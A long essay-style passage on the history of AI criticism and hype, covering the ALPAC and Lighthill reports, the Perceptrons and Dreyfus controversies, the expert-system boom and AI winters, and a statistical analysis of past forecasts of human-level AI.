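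The committee reported in 1966 that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". It also compared machine translation with human translation, which few enthusiasts had done. Human translators were not in short supply, and machine translation was slower and more expensive than ordinary translation once people had corrected the output. The committee recommended supporting research in computational linguistics and tools to help human translators.

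The government's response was harsher than the committee's advice. Muehlhauser quotes a standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, as saying that the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Supporters of the research called the report narrow and short-sighted, and they had some reason to. The committee had looked mainly at the needs of US government agencies translating from Russian, and a country with several official languages might have valued rough translations more.

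The report has held up well as an assessment of the systems of 1966, and it was also right about the near future. Useful machine translation arrived later, but the committee had limited its forecast to what it could foresee. Bar-Hillel had been less careful when he claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out the meaning of "pen" in "The box was in the pen."

### The perceptron controversy

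AI researchers were critics too. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe an early split between a school that used logic and studied problem solving and one that used statistics and studied learning. Minsky and Papert belonged to the first school. In 1969 they published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the learning machines that Rosenblatt had championed.

The simplest example of their kind of result concerns a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies the inputs by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold $t$. Suppose it should answer "yes" when exactly one input is 1. Four conditions must then hold:

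- With both inputs at 0, the total is 0 and the answer is "no", so $t \geq 0$.
- With only the first input at 1, the answer is "yes", so $w_1 > t$.
- With only the second at 1, the answer is "yes", so $w_2 > t$.
- With both at 1, the answer is "no", so $w_1 + w_2 \leq t$.

The second and third conditions give $w_1 + w_2 > 2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $2t$ is at least $t$, so $w_1 + w_2 > t$, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights works, however long the machine trains.

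Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. For example, a perceptron can tell whether an image has an odd number of black points only if at least one of its units is connected to every point. These proofs are correct, but they apply to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A network with another such layer can solve the two-input problem easily. Nobody then had a good general method for training such a network. Minsky and Papert's intuition was that adding layers would prove "sterile", though they presented this as a judgement for others to test. Even so, it resembles the reliance on uninformed intuition that Papert had accused Dreyfus of the year before, when he cited the perceptron proofs as a warning against it.

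People still dispute the book's effect. According to Russell and Norvig, as quoted by Muehlhauser, funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing as a result. Minsky and Papert argued in the 1988 edition that progress had already nearly stopped for lack of theory. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants, found that the decline had begun before 1969 and that researchers later simplified the story. In his account, many people took the book to show that neural networks in general had failed, though its proofs did not show this.

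The timing supports Olazaran against the simple version, since the decline began before the book appeared. The book may still have made the decline deeper and longer. Papert acknowledged in 1988 that there had been some hostility behind the work.

### Lighthill, McCarthy and Michie

In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill was an eminent applied mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics. His report appeared in 1973 with comments from researchers.

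Lighthill divided the subject into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that was mostly robot building. He thought the first two were worthwhile but disappointing, and the bridge was a failure. Its programs worked on toy problems but failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities grew too quickly. He wrote that people had entered the field around 1950 and 1960 with high hopes that were very far from fulfilled.

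John McCarthy's review of the Lighthill report made two main objections. The first was that AI researchers had known about the explosion of possibilities from the start, and that much of their work was an attempt to deal with it. The second was that Lighthill's three categories left out what McCarthy considered the main subject, the study of problem solving for its own sake, whether or not it led to products or explained the brain. The second objection is good. The first shows that Lighthill had discovered nothing new, but it doesn't show that researchers had solved the problem.

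McCarthy then listed the field's faults himself, which was rare in these disputes. He wrote that too many papers suffered from the "Look, ma, no hands" disease, in which someone got a computer to do something new and announced it without explaining what made the program work or what anyone could learn from it.

Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, had the most to lose. He defended machine intelligence as a subject in its own right and pointed to Edinburgh's robot Freddy, which could assemble simple toys from a heap of parts. Freddy showed that robots could do something, but gave little evidence that the same methods would work outside a laboratory. In the same year Michie published the 1972 survey, in which most respondents did not expect human-level machines within twenty years. Lighthill's account of disappointed hopes fitted the field's most famous members better than its ordinary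 researchers.

Britain then ended support for AI at all but two universities, according to one history Muehlhauser quotes. The effect was smaller worldwide. Another historian, Nils Nilsson, dates the start of AI's "boomtimes" to about 1975, because the promise of applications kept governments and industry funding the field.

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It found key words in what the user typed and turned the sentence into a question without understanding it. Weizenbaum was disturbed to see people confide in the program, and more disturbed when psychiatrists seriously proposed automated therapy.

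In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that a machine could not fully understand people because it would not have lived a human life. He also argued that computers ought not to do certain things even if they could, such as acting as judges or therapists. This second argument is moral rather than factual, so no improvement in computers could refute it.

McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title "An Unreasonable Book" and called it moralistic and incoherent. He complained that Weizenbaum would not name a specific task that computers could never perform, which made the factual argument impossible to test. McCarthy thought a therapy program would be moral if it cured people, but that computer science was not capable of producing one. He and Weizenbaum therefore largely agreed about what computers could do in 1976, but disagreed about whether success would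 make such a program moral.

### Recurring moves in the replies

Several of the moves in these exchanges return in later arguments about AI.

The most common response to a critic is to judge their credentials. Papert began by mocking a philosophy journal for intruding into control engineering, and later called Dreyfus incompetent. A critic's expertise is relevant, as the checkers mistake shows. But Papert also used Dreyfus's ignorance as a reason to dismiss his account of stagnation, part of which came from the direct experience of Oettinger and Bar-Hillel.

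Another move is to answer a stronger claim than the critic made. Papert wrote that Dreyfus "never even considers questions of computational capacity", but Dreyfus had said that only experiment could show how far newer and faster machines would extend what computers could do. Dreyfus gave the matter one sentence and no numbers, so Papert could fairly have called his treatment inadequate. The question was important because, by Muehlhauser's figures, a smartphone of 2015 was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704 that ran Bernstein's 1957 chess program.

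Critics also quoted selectively. Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying that chess programs could match textbook moves into the middle game. He left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that when the programs went wrong they would "commit absurdities".

A chess game provides the best example of treating one wrong statement as a refutation. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess", and described how a ten-year-old had beaten the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the game with his remark about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting what later ones could do.

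He was right about the sentence, but Papert fairly answered that Dreyfus had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that a boundary was near. Greenblatt's program was good evidence against a boundary at that level of play, but it had no bearing on whether people play chess by searching or whether computers would soon understand language. Dreyfus's story about the ten-year-old was no better as evidence, since it concerned a few games by a program that still had bugs.

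The hardest response to document is agreeing with a critic in private while staying silent in public. Dreyfus later said that AI researchers at MIT dared not be seen having lunch with him. Weizenbaum, who rejected many of Dreyfus's views, recalled making a point of eating with him because he thought the others were treating Dreyfus badly. These recollections are evidence of social pressure, but not of how many people secretly agreed with Dreyfus.

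Papert wrote in his preface that people he did not name had told him not to bother defending Simon, because others in AI really had made false claims, and not to bother with Dreyfus's account of chess, because machine translation really had run into difficulties. He added that everyone knew, without Dreyfus's help, that resolving ambiguity was a serious problem. Specialists could read about such problems in technical reports. Newell, for example, had written in 1962 that most of the problems in organising his group's programs remained at least partly unsolved. Newspaper readers were more likely to have heard the forecasts.

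The critics made themselves easy to dismiss. Taube compared AI to phrenology, and Dreyfus compared it to alchemy and said that continued optimism bordered on "self-delusion". Lighthill speculated that men might build robots to make up for being unable to bear children. Sweeping claims of impossibility did even more harm, because a single program could discredit the critics who made them, as Greenblatt's did. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Armstrong and colleagues quote, thought that researchers might have acted on some of Dreyfus's comments much earlier if he had made them less aggressively.

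### Whether the field was right to ignore Dreyfus

Historians disagree about the merit of Dreyfus's criticism. Muehlhauser took from Pamela McCorduck's history of AI the impression that Dreyfus argued poorly, knew little about the field and deserved to be ignored. Crevier and another historian, Harvey Newquist, gave him the impression that Dreyfus was right on many points despite his tone and some overstatement. Muehlhauser expected to side with McCorduck, but after reading the 1965 paper he decided that its criticisms of 1960s AI were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that the few replies from AI researchers often misrepresented the paper. He admits that he read it knowing how the next fifty years had gone.

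Papert's memo supports part of McCorduck's case, since Dreyfus did make technical mistakes and misquote people. But those mistakes mostly affect his theory of what digital computers can never do. His list of failed forecasts still holds, as does his warning that success on easy cases is little evidence of success on hard ones. He was much closer to the truth than Simon or Minsky about how fast AI would progress over the next ten or twenty years.

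Armstrong and colleagues think it was reasonable to doubt Dreyfus in 1965, because he was an outsider contradicting the experts, philosophy had contributed little to AI beyond logic, and most confident outsiders are wrong. Rejecting his analysis was nevertheless a mistake. They suggest that researchers should at least have allowed that he might be right, and watched to see whether the pattern of success, excitement and stalling continued. That would have taken little effort, and they could have done it without accepting his views on fringe consciousness.

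## Warnings from inside the field, 1976 to 1993

AI researchers had dismissed Dreyfus partly because he was an outsider, but Drew McDermott was a computer scientist who worked on AI himself. McDermott (1976) began *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* by conceding that the field had always been "on the border of respectability". He wrote that researchers defended their dignity when critics said so, but were privately proud of exploring weird ideas. Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that McDermott worried this taste for weird ideas had combined with hacker culture to cripple the field's self-discipline. McDermott's paper ridicules three bad habits, which he admitted to having himself.

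### Names that promise too much

The best known of these habits is the "wishful mnemonic". Programmers have to name the parts of a program, but what the names mean in English doesn't affect what the program does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's examples, UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised him to name the loop G0034 instead, and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

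McDermott criticized the name of the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program by Newell and Simon. GPS compared its current position with the desired one, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes McDermott as saying that the name had caused "a lot of needless excitement", and that a better one would have been "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". This name describes how the program searched a network of possible positions, connected by operations, using the differences it noticed as the local features that guided it.

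The duller name also makes it easier to ask what happens when the local features are a bad guide. C2 Wiki mentions a standard example, the Sussman anomaly. Toy block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that deals with one difference at a time may start with "A on B". It moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to get B onto C. If it starts with "B on C", it puts B on top of the existing pile and then has to dismantle the pile to reach A. The solution takes three moves (C to the table, B onto C, A onto B), but finding it means considering both requirements together. A reader who knew only the name General Problem Solver would not expect it to have difficulty with three blocks.

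McDermott's test can't show that a program lacks understanding. It only removes a name that the programmer hasn't justified, so that people have to judge the program by what it does. McDermott also treats the mistake as an honest one, since the programmer is the first person the name misleads. Mitchell extends the argument to benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. When a program beats people on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name, newspapers report that computers read better than people, even if the test covers only a narrow part of reading.

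Another habit was to assume that a program's parts would work well together as long as they could communicate in English. The third was to describe programs that nobody had written. A researcher builds version I, identifies its shortcomings, and then behaves as if that were the same as having written version II. According to Ireson-Paine, McDermott thought this held back further research.

McDermott closed by writing that most AI workers were responsible people, and that other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults. He offered this as an article of faith, so although his paper is good evidence that the habits existed, it doesn't show how common they were or whether AI was worse than other fields.

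### R1 and the expert-system boom

During the 1970s many researchers gave up on general problem solving and began writing programs with detailed knowledge of one subject. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) describes how these expert systems worked. Programmers wrote a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and kept them separate from the "inference engine", the general-purpose program that applied them. The engine could work by forward chaining, drawing whatever conclusions the rules allowed from the known facts, or by backward chaining, starting from a possible conclusion, such as a diagnosis, and looking for rules and facts to support it.

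R1 was the great commercial success. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott) wrote it in 1978 for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold minicomputers as collections of parts, and when its staff made a mistake in an order, it had to supply the missing parts free. R1 checked and completed the orders by forward chaining. For example, a simplified rule might add a controller if the order includes a disk drive but no controller to run it. The extra controller may then fill the cabinet, so another rule adds a second cabinet, and this continues until no rule applies.

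R1 went into use in 1980 and eventually had about 2,500 rules. By 1986 it had processed some 80,000 orders, with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, says it was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year by then, though another estimate is $25 million. By either estimate R1 worked, but its job was unusually suitable. DEC had a complete list of its own parts, employed the people who knew how they fitted together, and could check a configuration by assembling it.

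Other systems saved far less. By 1988, according to the same textbook, the chemical company DuPont was using 100 expert systems that together saved about $10 million a year, or $100,000 each on average. On these figures, R1 saved as much as 400 average DuPont systems. The two companies may have counted savings differently, and a small system could still repay its cost, but anyone who took R1 as typical would have greatly overestimated how much the next system would save.

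Many people did expect more. Senator puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 alone, and Russell and Norvig write that nearly every major American corporation had its own AI group. In a 1984 article, the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. The journalist who edited that article, and who wrote Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, later asked him how the prediction had held up. Hayes-Roth laughed, said "You've got a mean streak", and acknowledged that AI had not lived up to expectations.

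The term "expert system" was a wishful mnemonic. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, described meeting a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park entirely for expert-systems companies. The developer thought these programs contained everything a person knew and behaved like that person. When Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied, "No, but that's what expert systems are."

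A program could also do exactly the task it was named for and still disappoint. Senator points out that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's work. If diagnosis takes a tenth of the working day, even a perfect diagnostic program can free no more than a tenth of the doctor's time.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the replies to it

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Its designers relied on machines with many processors working in parallel and on logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for what follows from them.

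Other countries responded to the plan years before it produced any results. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which included work on autonomous vehicles. In Britain, the Alvey report led the government to restore the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. Competition between governments now created pressure to make promises, since each could cite a rival's promise as a reason to fund its own researchers. Much of the money paid for chip design and other computing research, so the fate of these programmes is a poor measure of AI alone.

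Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI had been scarce, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He worried that the new fad would create romantic expectations and then great disappointment, "as happened before". His testimony is valuable because he was describing his own community and gained nothing by admitting it. But scarcity can't fully explain the exaggeration, because the promises were still growing two years later, when a DARPA official told Schank that the agency had more research money than there were researchers to spend it on.

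### The 1984 panel

The phrase "AI winter" became public at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, during a panel moderated by Drew McDermott. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is a transcript of that panel. McDermott described a worst case five years ahead in which the Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its vehicles "fail to roll", the Fifth Generation makes no progress, every startup fails, and the large companies lose interest. Nobody in this scenario can get money for anything connected with AI, and everyone hurriedly renames their research projects. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", an echo of "nuclear winter".

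He then said he did not think this very likely, "nor even a milder version of it", but he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent the winter. Mitchell, like many later writers, quotes the scenario without mentioning that he thought it unlikely, which makes him look more prescient than he was.

Schank was the most worried. His concern was big business, and he thought the press and the public hardly mattered. Large companies were setting up AI groups whose members had often only read a book on the subject. He feared that when these groups fell short, company presidents would complain to senior Pentagon officials, and research would suffer even if AI itself was sound. He admitted that he had overclaimed too. Ten years earlier his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could do all the things he had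 promised in ten years. "I haven't done them," he told the audience. Although he had just started a software company, he also feared that researchers would abandon science to build products.

The other speakers were calmer:

- Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shakeout among the companies selling expert systems and specialised machines. He thought that a few key successes would keep government money coming.
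- B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. He complained of a widespread belief that simple designs could do anything if only they had more rules and faster computers.
- John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI. In his experience they usually expected less of a proposed system than he did, and he thought that when one fell short they would simply become better informed.
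- Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, found that the public had a vague faith in what computers could do, but modest expectations of any particular use.

Someone in the audience asked for examples of successful expert systems other than R1. John McDermott named several, but he could not say how much anyone used the ones outside DEC or how much money they saved.

Later accounts have confused who gave the warning and what it was. *AI winter*, an archived encyclopedia article, attributes the warning at the meeting to Schank and Marvin Minsky, but Minsky was not on the panel. The article also describes a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders. The transcript contains no such sequence, and Schank's version left out the press.

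The panel's forecasts were poor. Ohlander was right about the shakeout, but the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988. Most of the panelists underestimated how bad the collapse would be, even though they were experienced insiders who had met specifically to discuss the possibility of one.

### Why the boom ended

The market for Lisp machines collapsed first, in 1987. These specialised computers ran Lisp, the language most AI researchers programmed in. Manufacturers had sold only about 7,000 of them by 1988. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo had far more customers, and Senator writes that the specialised machines could not keep up. Lisp machine makers would probably have struggled even if nobody had exaggerated what AI could do.

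Maintenance was another problem. Every new product at a company like DEC required new or altered rules, and a new rule could interfere with old ones. A system with 2,500 rules has about 3.1 million pairs. Most never interact, but whoever adds a rule has to work out which existing rules it affects. The programs could not learn, so people had to make every change by hand.

Expert systems were also brittle, meaning that their answers became unreliable at the edge of what the rules covered. A human specialist can fall back on common sense, but the rules contained none. Many firms sold "shells", which were inference engines without any rules, but customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge for their own industry. Collecting that knowledge accounted for most of the cost of an expert system.

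The AI researcher James Hendler gives a different explanation, summarised in Wilson's *NLP Meets the World* (2025). Hendler blames cuts in American research funding in the 1970s, whose effects took five to ten years to appear as existing projects ran out. He adds that researchers "disowned" expert systems once these succeeded in industry, and turned to topics where they had made less progress. He also blames cheap hardware, but does not list the overselling of expert systems as a cause. His argument about funding is the weakest part because, according to Nilsson's history, government and industry sustained overall funding from about 1975 to 1985.

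Senator blames overclaiming, and his first lesson from the period is that researchers should be careful about their claims. Hype probably made the fall steeper, because a company that had expected an expert system to replace its specialists would have had more reason to abandon the technology than one that had bought it as a useful component. But the technical and commercial problems were real regardless of the promises, so we can't judge from the size of the collapse how much of it was due to hype.

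Expert-system technology remained in use. Database companies such as Oracle built rule processing into their ordinary products, and several of the best-known expert-system firms survived for another decade or more. Carnegie Group, for example, lasted until a British company bought it in 1998.

### How many winters there were

Historians date the second winter fairly consistently. Mitchell says it began in the late 1980s, and Senator says it lasted until the mid-1990s. According to the encyclopedia article, expert systems slowly reached their low point in 1993.

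Accounts agree much less about the first AI winter. Senator places it between the mid-1970s and 1980. Russell and Norvig describe a "dose of reality" from 1966 to 1973, and Nilsson describes a boom that began at about the same time as Senator's winter. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered MIT's AI laboratory being in "explosive growth" in 1974, and noticing only a few years later that the problems were looking harder.

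Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the field. Machine translation lost its American funding after 1966, neural networks lost theirs around 1970, and British AI suffered after 1973, while expert systems were attracting money by the late 1970s. If a winter requires funding and interest to fall across the whole field, the evidence for the second winter is much stronger than for the first. The bolder version of the appeal to the hype cycle predicts another winter on the grounds that winters have regularly followed booms, but it is based on at most two cases, one of which is doubtful.

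### Avoiding the words

People did rename their work, as in Drew McDermott's worst case, and some did so before the AI winter began. In 1984, a businessman in the audience said his company was trying to drop the term "AI" and was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems". When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised not to use "artificial intelligence" on job applications. Senator notes that people writing research proposals during AI winters use terms such as "decision support" and "optimization" instead. In the 1990s and 2000s, machine learning researchers, who wrote programs that learned from data, were often quick to say that their subject was not AI.

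Some of this was an improvement by McDermott's own standard, since "optimization" describes what a program does. But it also distorted the record. If people stop calling a technique AI once it works, someone who later counts the promises made for "AI" will miss successes and overestimate how often the promises failed.

Researchers also stopped talking about human-level machines, and some of the field's founders regretted this. MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) reports on a panel that included Minsky and called for a return to research driven by curiosity instead of narrow applications. But the breakthrough of 2012 came in getting computers to interpret images, one of the specific problems that funders had favoured during the second winter.

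Later forecasters have had little evidence from this period to use. Muehlhauser examined one search for published forecasts of human-level AI, which found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the brain's computing power and extrapolated the growth of computers to predict when they would match it. No survey is known from between 1972 and 2005, so there is also no way to see how the expert-system boom or its collapse changed researchers' expectations.

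When forecasts became more common again, they came from a narrow group. Of the 65 forecasts in the collection, 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 came from people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The compilers had links to both groups, so they may have missed forecasts by others.

Researchers in the 1980s had no tested method for predicting human-level AI, so more forecasts might not have been good ones, and declining to name a date was a reasonable response to the failures of the 1960s. But they could have given wide ranges or probabilities, as Good had done, and revised them as the evidence changed. Because so few did, the field's record of forecasts comes largely from its founders, who were unusually optimistic, and includes almost nothing from the more cautious researchers who came after them.

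## Do past failed predictions discredit new ones?

The appeal to the hype cycle relies on the record of past predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed that record as data in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied advanced AI, had searched the literature from 1950 onward and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

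The predictions came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year given a 50 percent probability. If someone had predicted only when a machine somewhat below or above human level would arrive, he used that date unchanged.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. About a third of the dates (34 of 95) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. One cynical explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala thought the cluster was only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

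They rejected another cynical explanation, the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala also had a general reason to distrust predicted dates for human-level AI. Research on expertise finds that experts judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict human-level AI decades ahead get almost no such feedback. The two researchers concluded that everyone should be much less certain about any date.

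But being less certain about when human-level AI will arrive doesn't mean expecting it later. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure that it will arrive between 2040 and 2050, and a critic persuades her to widen the range to 2030 to 2080. She now has to take both 2035 and 2075 more seriously. People who appeal to the hype cycle usually want to move every forecast later, but the lack of feedback can't justify that by itself, because it affects pessimists too.

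### The misread column

The paper's most damaging claim was that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, which, if true, would leave little reason to ask experts. Among 62 supposed experts, 34 percent chose dates 16 to 25 years ahead, and among 33 supposed non-experts, 39 percent did.

This claim came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasts, noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached their prediction. The label "expert authority" in that column covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Exactly 62 predictions had this label. Sotala thought this must be what had happened, and both he and Armstrong accepted that the finding was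 an error.

Several people therefore appeared in both groups, including I. J. Good, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who attributed the disputed forecast to Minsky, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert. Most labels were less absurd, but the groups were too mixed to support any conclusion about expertise. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues also contains the mistaken claim.

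Armstrong then counted the predictions again in four groups: people working on AGI, other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. The table combines his new counts with median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which used the first year in which each person seemed to think human-level AI would be more likely than not.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
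|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

AGI researchers expected human-level AI soonest. Other AI researchers expected it later, but fifty years sooner than people with no connection to the field. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but thought that every group except the last still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

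The preference is much stronger in some groups than in others. If the AGI researchers had spread their predictions evenly over the next 75 years, apart from the 8 percent that were later, about 18 percent would have fallen in that 15-year window. The real figure was three times as high. For other AI researchers, the same calculation gives 15 percent against a real figure of 27 percent. (An even spread is only a rough standard, since nobody has to think all years equally likely.)

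The correction doesn't show that the experts were right. AGI researchers may expect AGI soon because they know more, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected it soon. The data can't separate these explanations.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala also made an argument that didn't depend on the misread column. By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had failed. The failed predictions were similar to the whole collection in how far ahead their dates were, so the newer ones probably had the same errors.

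AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why past failed predictions don't necessarily discredit new ones. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, as have the two shorter ones from 1990 and the shortest from 2000. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. Short predictions fail first, so failed predictions should look shorter than the rest even if forecasters' habits never change. If they look the same, later forecasters must have chosen distant dates less often than earlier ones did.

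All six predictions made before 1980 were for less than the collection's median of 30 years ahead. If early forecasters were no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be less than 2 percent. But forecasters before 2000 looked about as far ahead as those after 2000.

The second result is some evidence for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. A forecaster can reasonably keep naming the same distance as the decades pass, though it can look like a failure to learn from events. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3 percent chance of arriving in any year will have a median forecast of about 23 years. If it hasn't arrived ten years later and she still believes the 3 percent figure, her median will still be 23 years away. She is making a mistake only if those ten years should have changed her estimate.

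Muehlhauser thought a weaker form of the joke deserved attention. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may avoid predicting less than ten years, because they can't see a path to it, or more than fifty, because that sounds overconfident. Looking at a chart of forecasts up to 2016, he judged by eye that the median predicted date had moved about one year later each year.

That pattern later broke. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. That date was 24 years away, well within the familiar cluster, but it was 13 years earlier than the date from their survey a year before, which had been 38 years away. People who were only repeating a comfortable number would not have moved that far, though the change doesn't show that they had good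 reasons for it.

### Whose predictions failed

Muehlhauser found that the great wave of hype about human-level AI ran from 1956 to 1973, since the boom of the 1980s was mostly about narrow expert systems. People who cite past failures to discredit new predictions often say that human-level AI has been overpromised again and again, but the record looks more like one large failure of prediction followed by scattered individual ones.

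The collected predictions also come mostly from a few groups. The first AI scientists, the futurists of the 1990s and the people interviewed in 2011 and 2012 made about 70 percent of the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser examined. The interviewees were as different as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, but they all answered nearly the same questions within two years, so Muehlhauser found it tempting to treat the series as a survey. He also found other forecasts that belonged in the collection but were missing from it.

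If two forecasters both assume that chess reveals the core of intelligence, and the assumption is wrong, both forecasts fail for the same reason. Counting them as two independent failures exaggerates the evidence against a third forecaster who doesn't share the assumption.

Some collections leave out successful predictions by design. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) sorts forecasts into "closed (falsified)" and "open", with no category for predictions that came true. Its settled forecasts would all be failures whether one in ten or nine in ten of the predictions people made had come true. Such a list can remind people that confident experts have been wrong, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

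Its entries also need checking. It presents the 1970 forecast as a genuine quotation, though Minsky denied making it. It also lists the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and calls this incorrect because the number of practising radiologists in the US has grown. That growth is a good reason to reject Hinton's accompanying advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show whether the programs read scans better, since hospitals might need more radiologists even if the programs did.

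Counting a forecaster's successes can lead to a different view of them than listing their failures. The archive lists a failed forecast that Kurzweil made in 1999, the year he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess predictions from that book, the results were "surprisingly good", although Kurzweil's own assessment of his predictions was very inaccurate.

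### What a bad record does to a new claim

Suppose a company with a bad record announces a breakthrough every year, regardless of what its researchers have found. How much should its next announcement change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let $H$ mean that the claim is true and $A$ that the company announces it. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid A)}{P(\text{not } H \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid H)}{P(A \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}.$$

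The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds that the claim is true before the announcement. The fraction before it is the probability that the company would make the announcement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it would do so if the claim is false. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the announcement.

A company that always announces success is equally likely to do so whether its claim is true or false, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the announcement doesn't change the odds in either direction.

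The table shows this for 1,000 possible breakthroughs, of which 100 are real, so that the prior is 10 percent.

| Company | Announces if real | Announces if not real | Announcements that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always announces | 100% | 100% | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Exaggerates, but knows something | 90% | 30% | 90 of 360, or 25% |
| Announces more when it has less | 50% | 80% | 50 of 770, or 6.5% |

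The company in the second row is wrong three times out of four, and with 270 false announcements, critics would be right to call it a source of hype. Each announcement should still raise a listener's estimate that the breakthrough is real from 10 percent to 25 percent, because the company is three times as likely to make an announcement when the breakthrough is real as when it isn't. A source with a high failure rate can therefore be useful if most claims of that kind are false to begin with.

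An announcement makes a claim less likely only in the third row, where companies announce more often when they have nothing than when they have real results. This can happen, since a company that is running out of money might promote itself hardest when its research is going badly, while a successful rival keeps its results secret. But a critic needs evidence of this pattern to treat an announcement as a sign that a company has nothing. A list of failures is not enough, because it doesn't show how often the company announced real results, or how often it stayed silent when it had none.

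The word "discount" obscures this difference. If the company's chief executive claims to be 90 percent sure and the prior is 10 percent, a listener who ignores the announcement stays at 10 percent, far below the executive's figure. The plain version of the appeal justifies that large discount, but it doesn't justify going below 10 percent.

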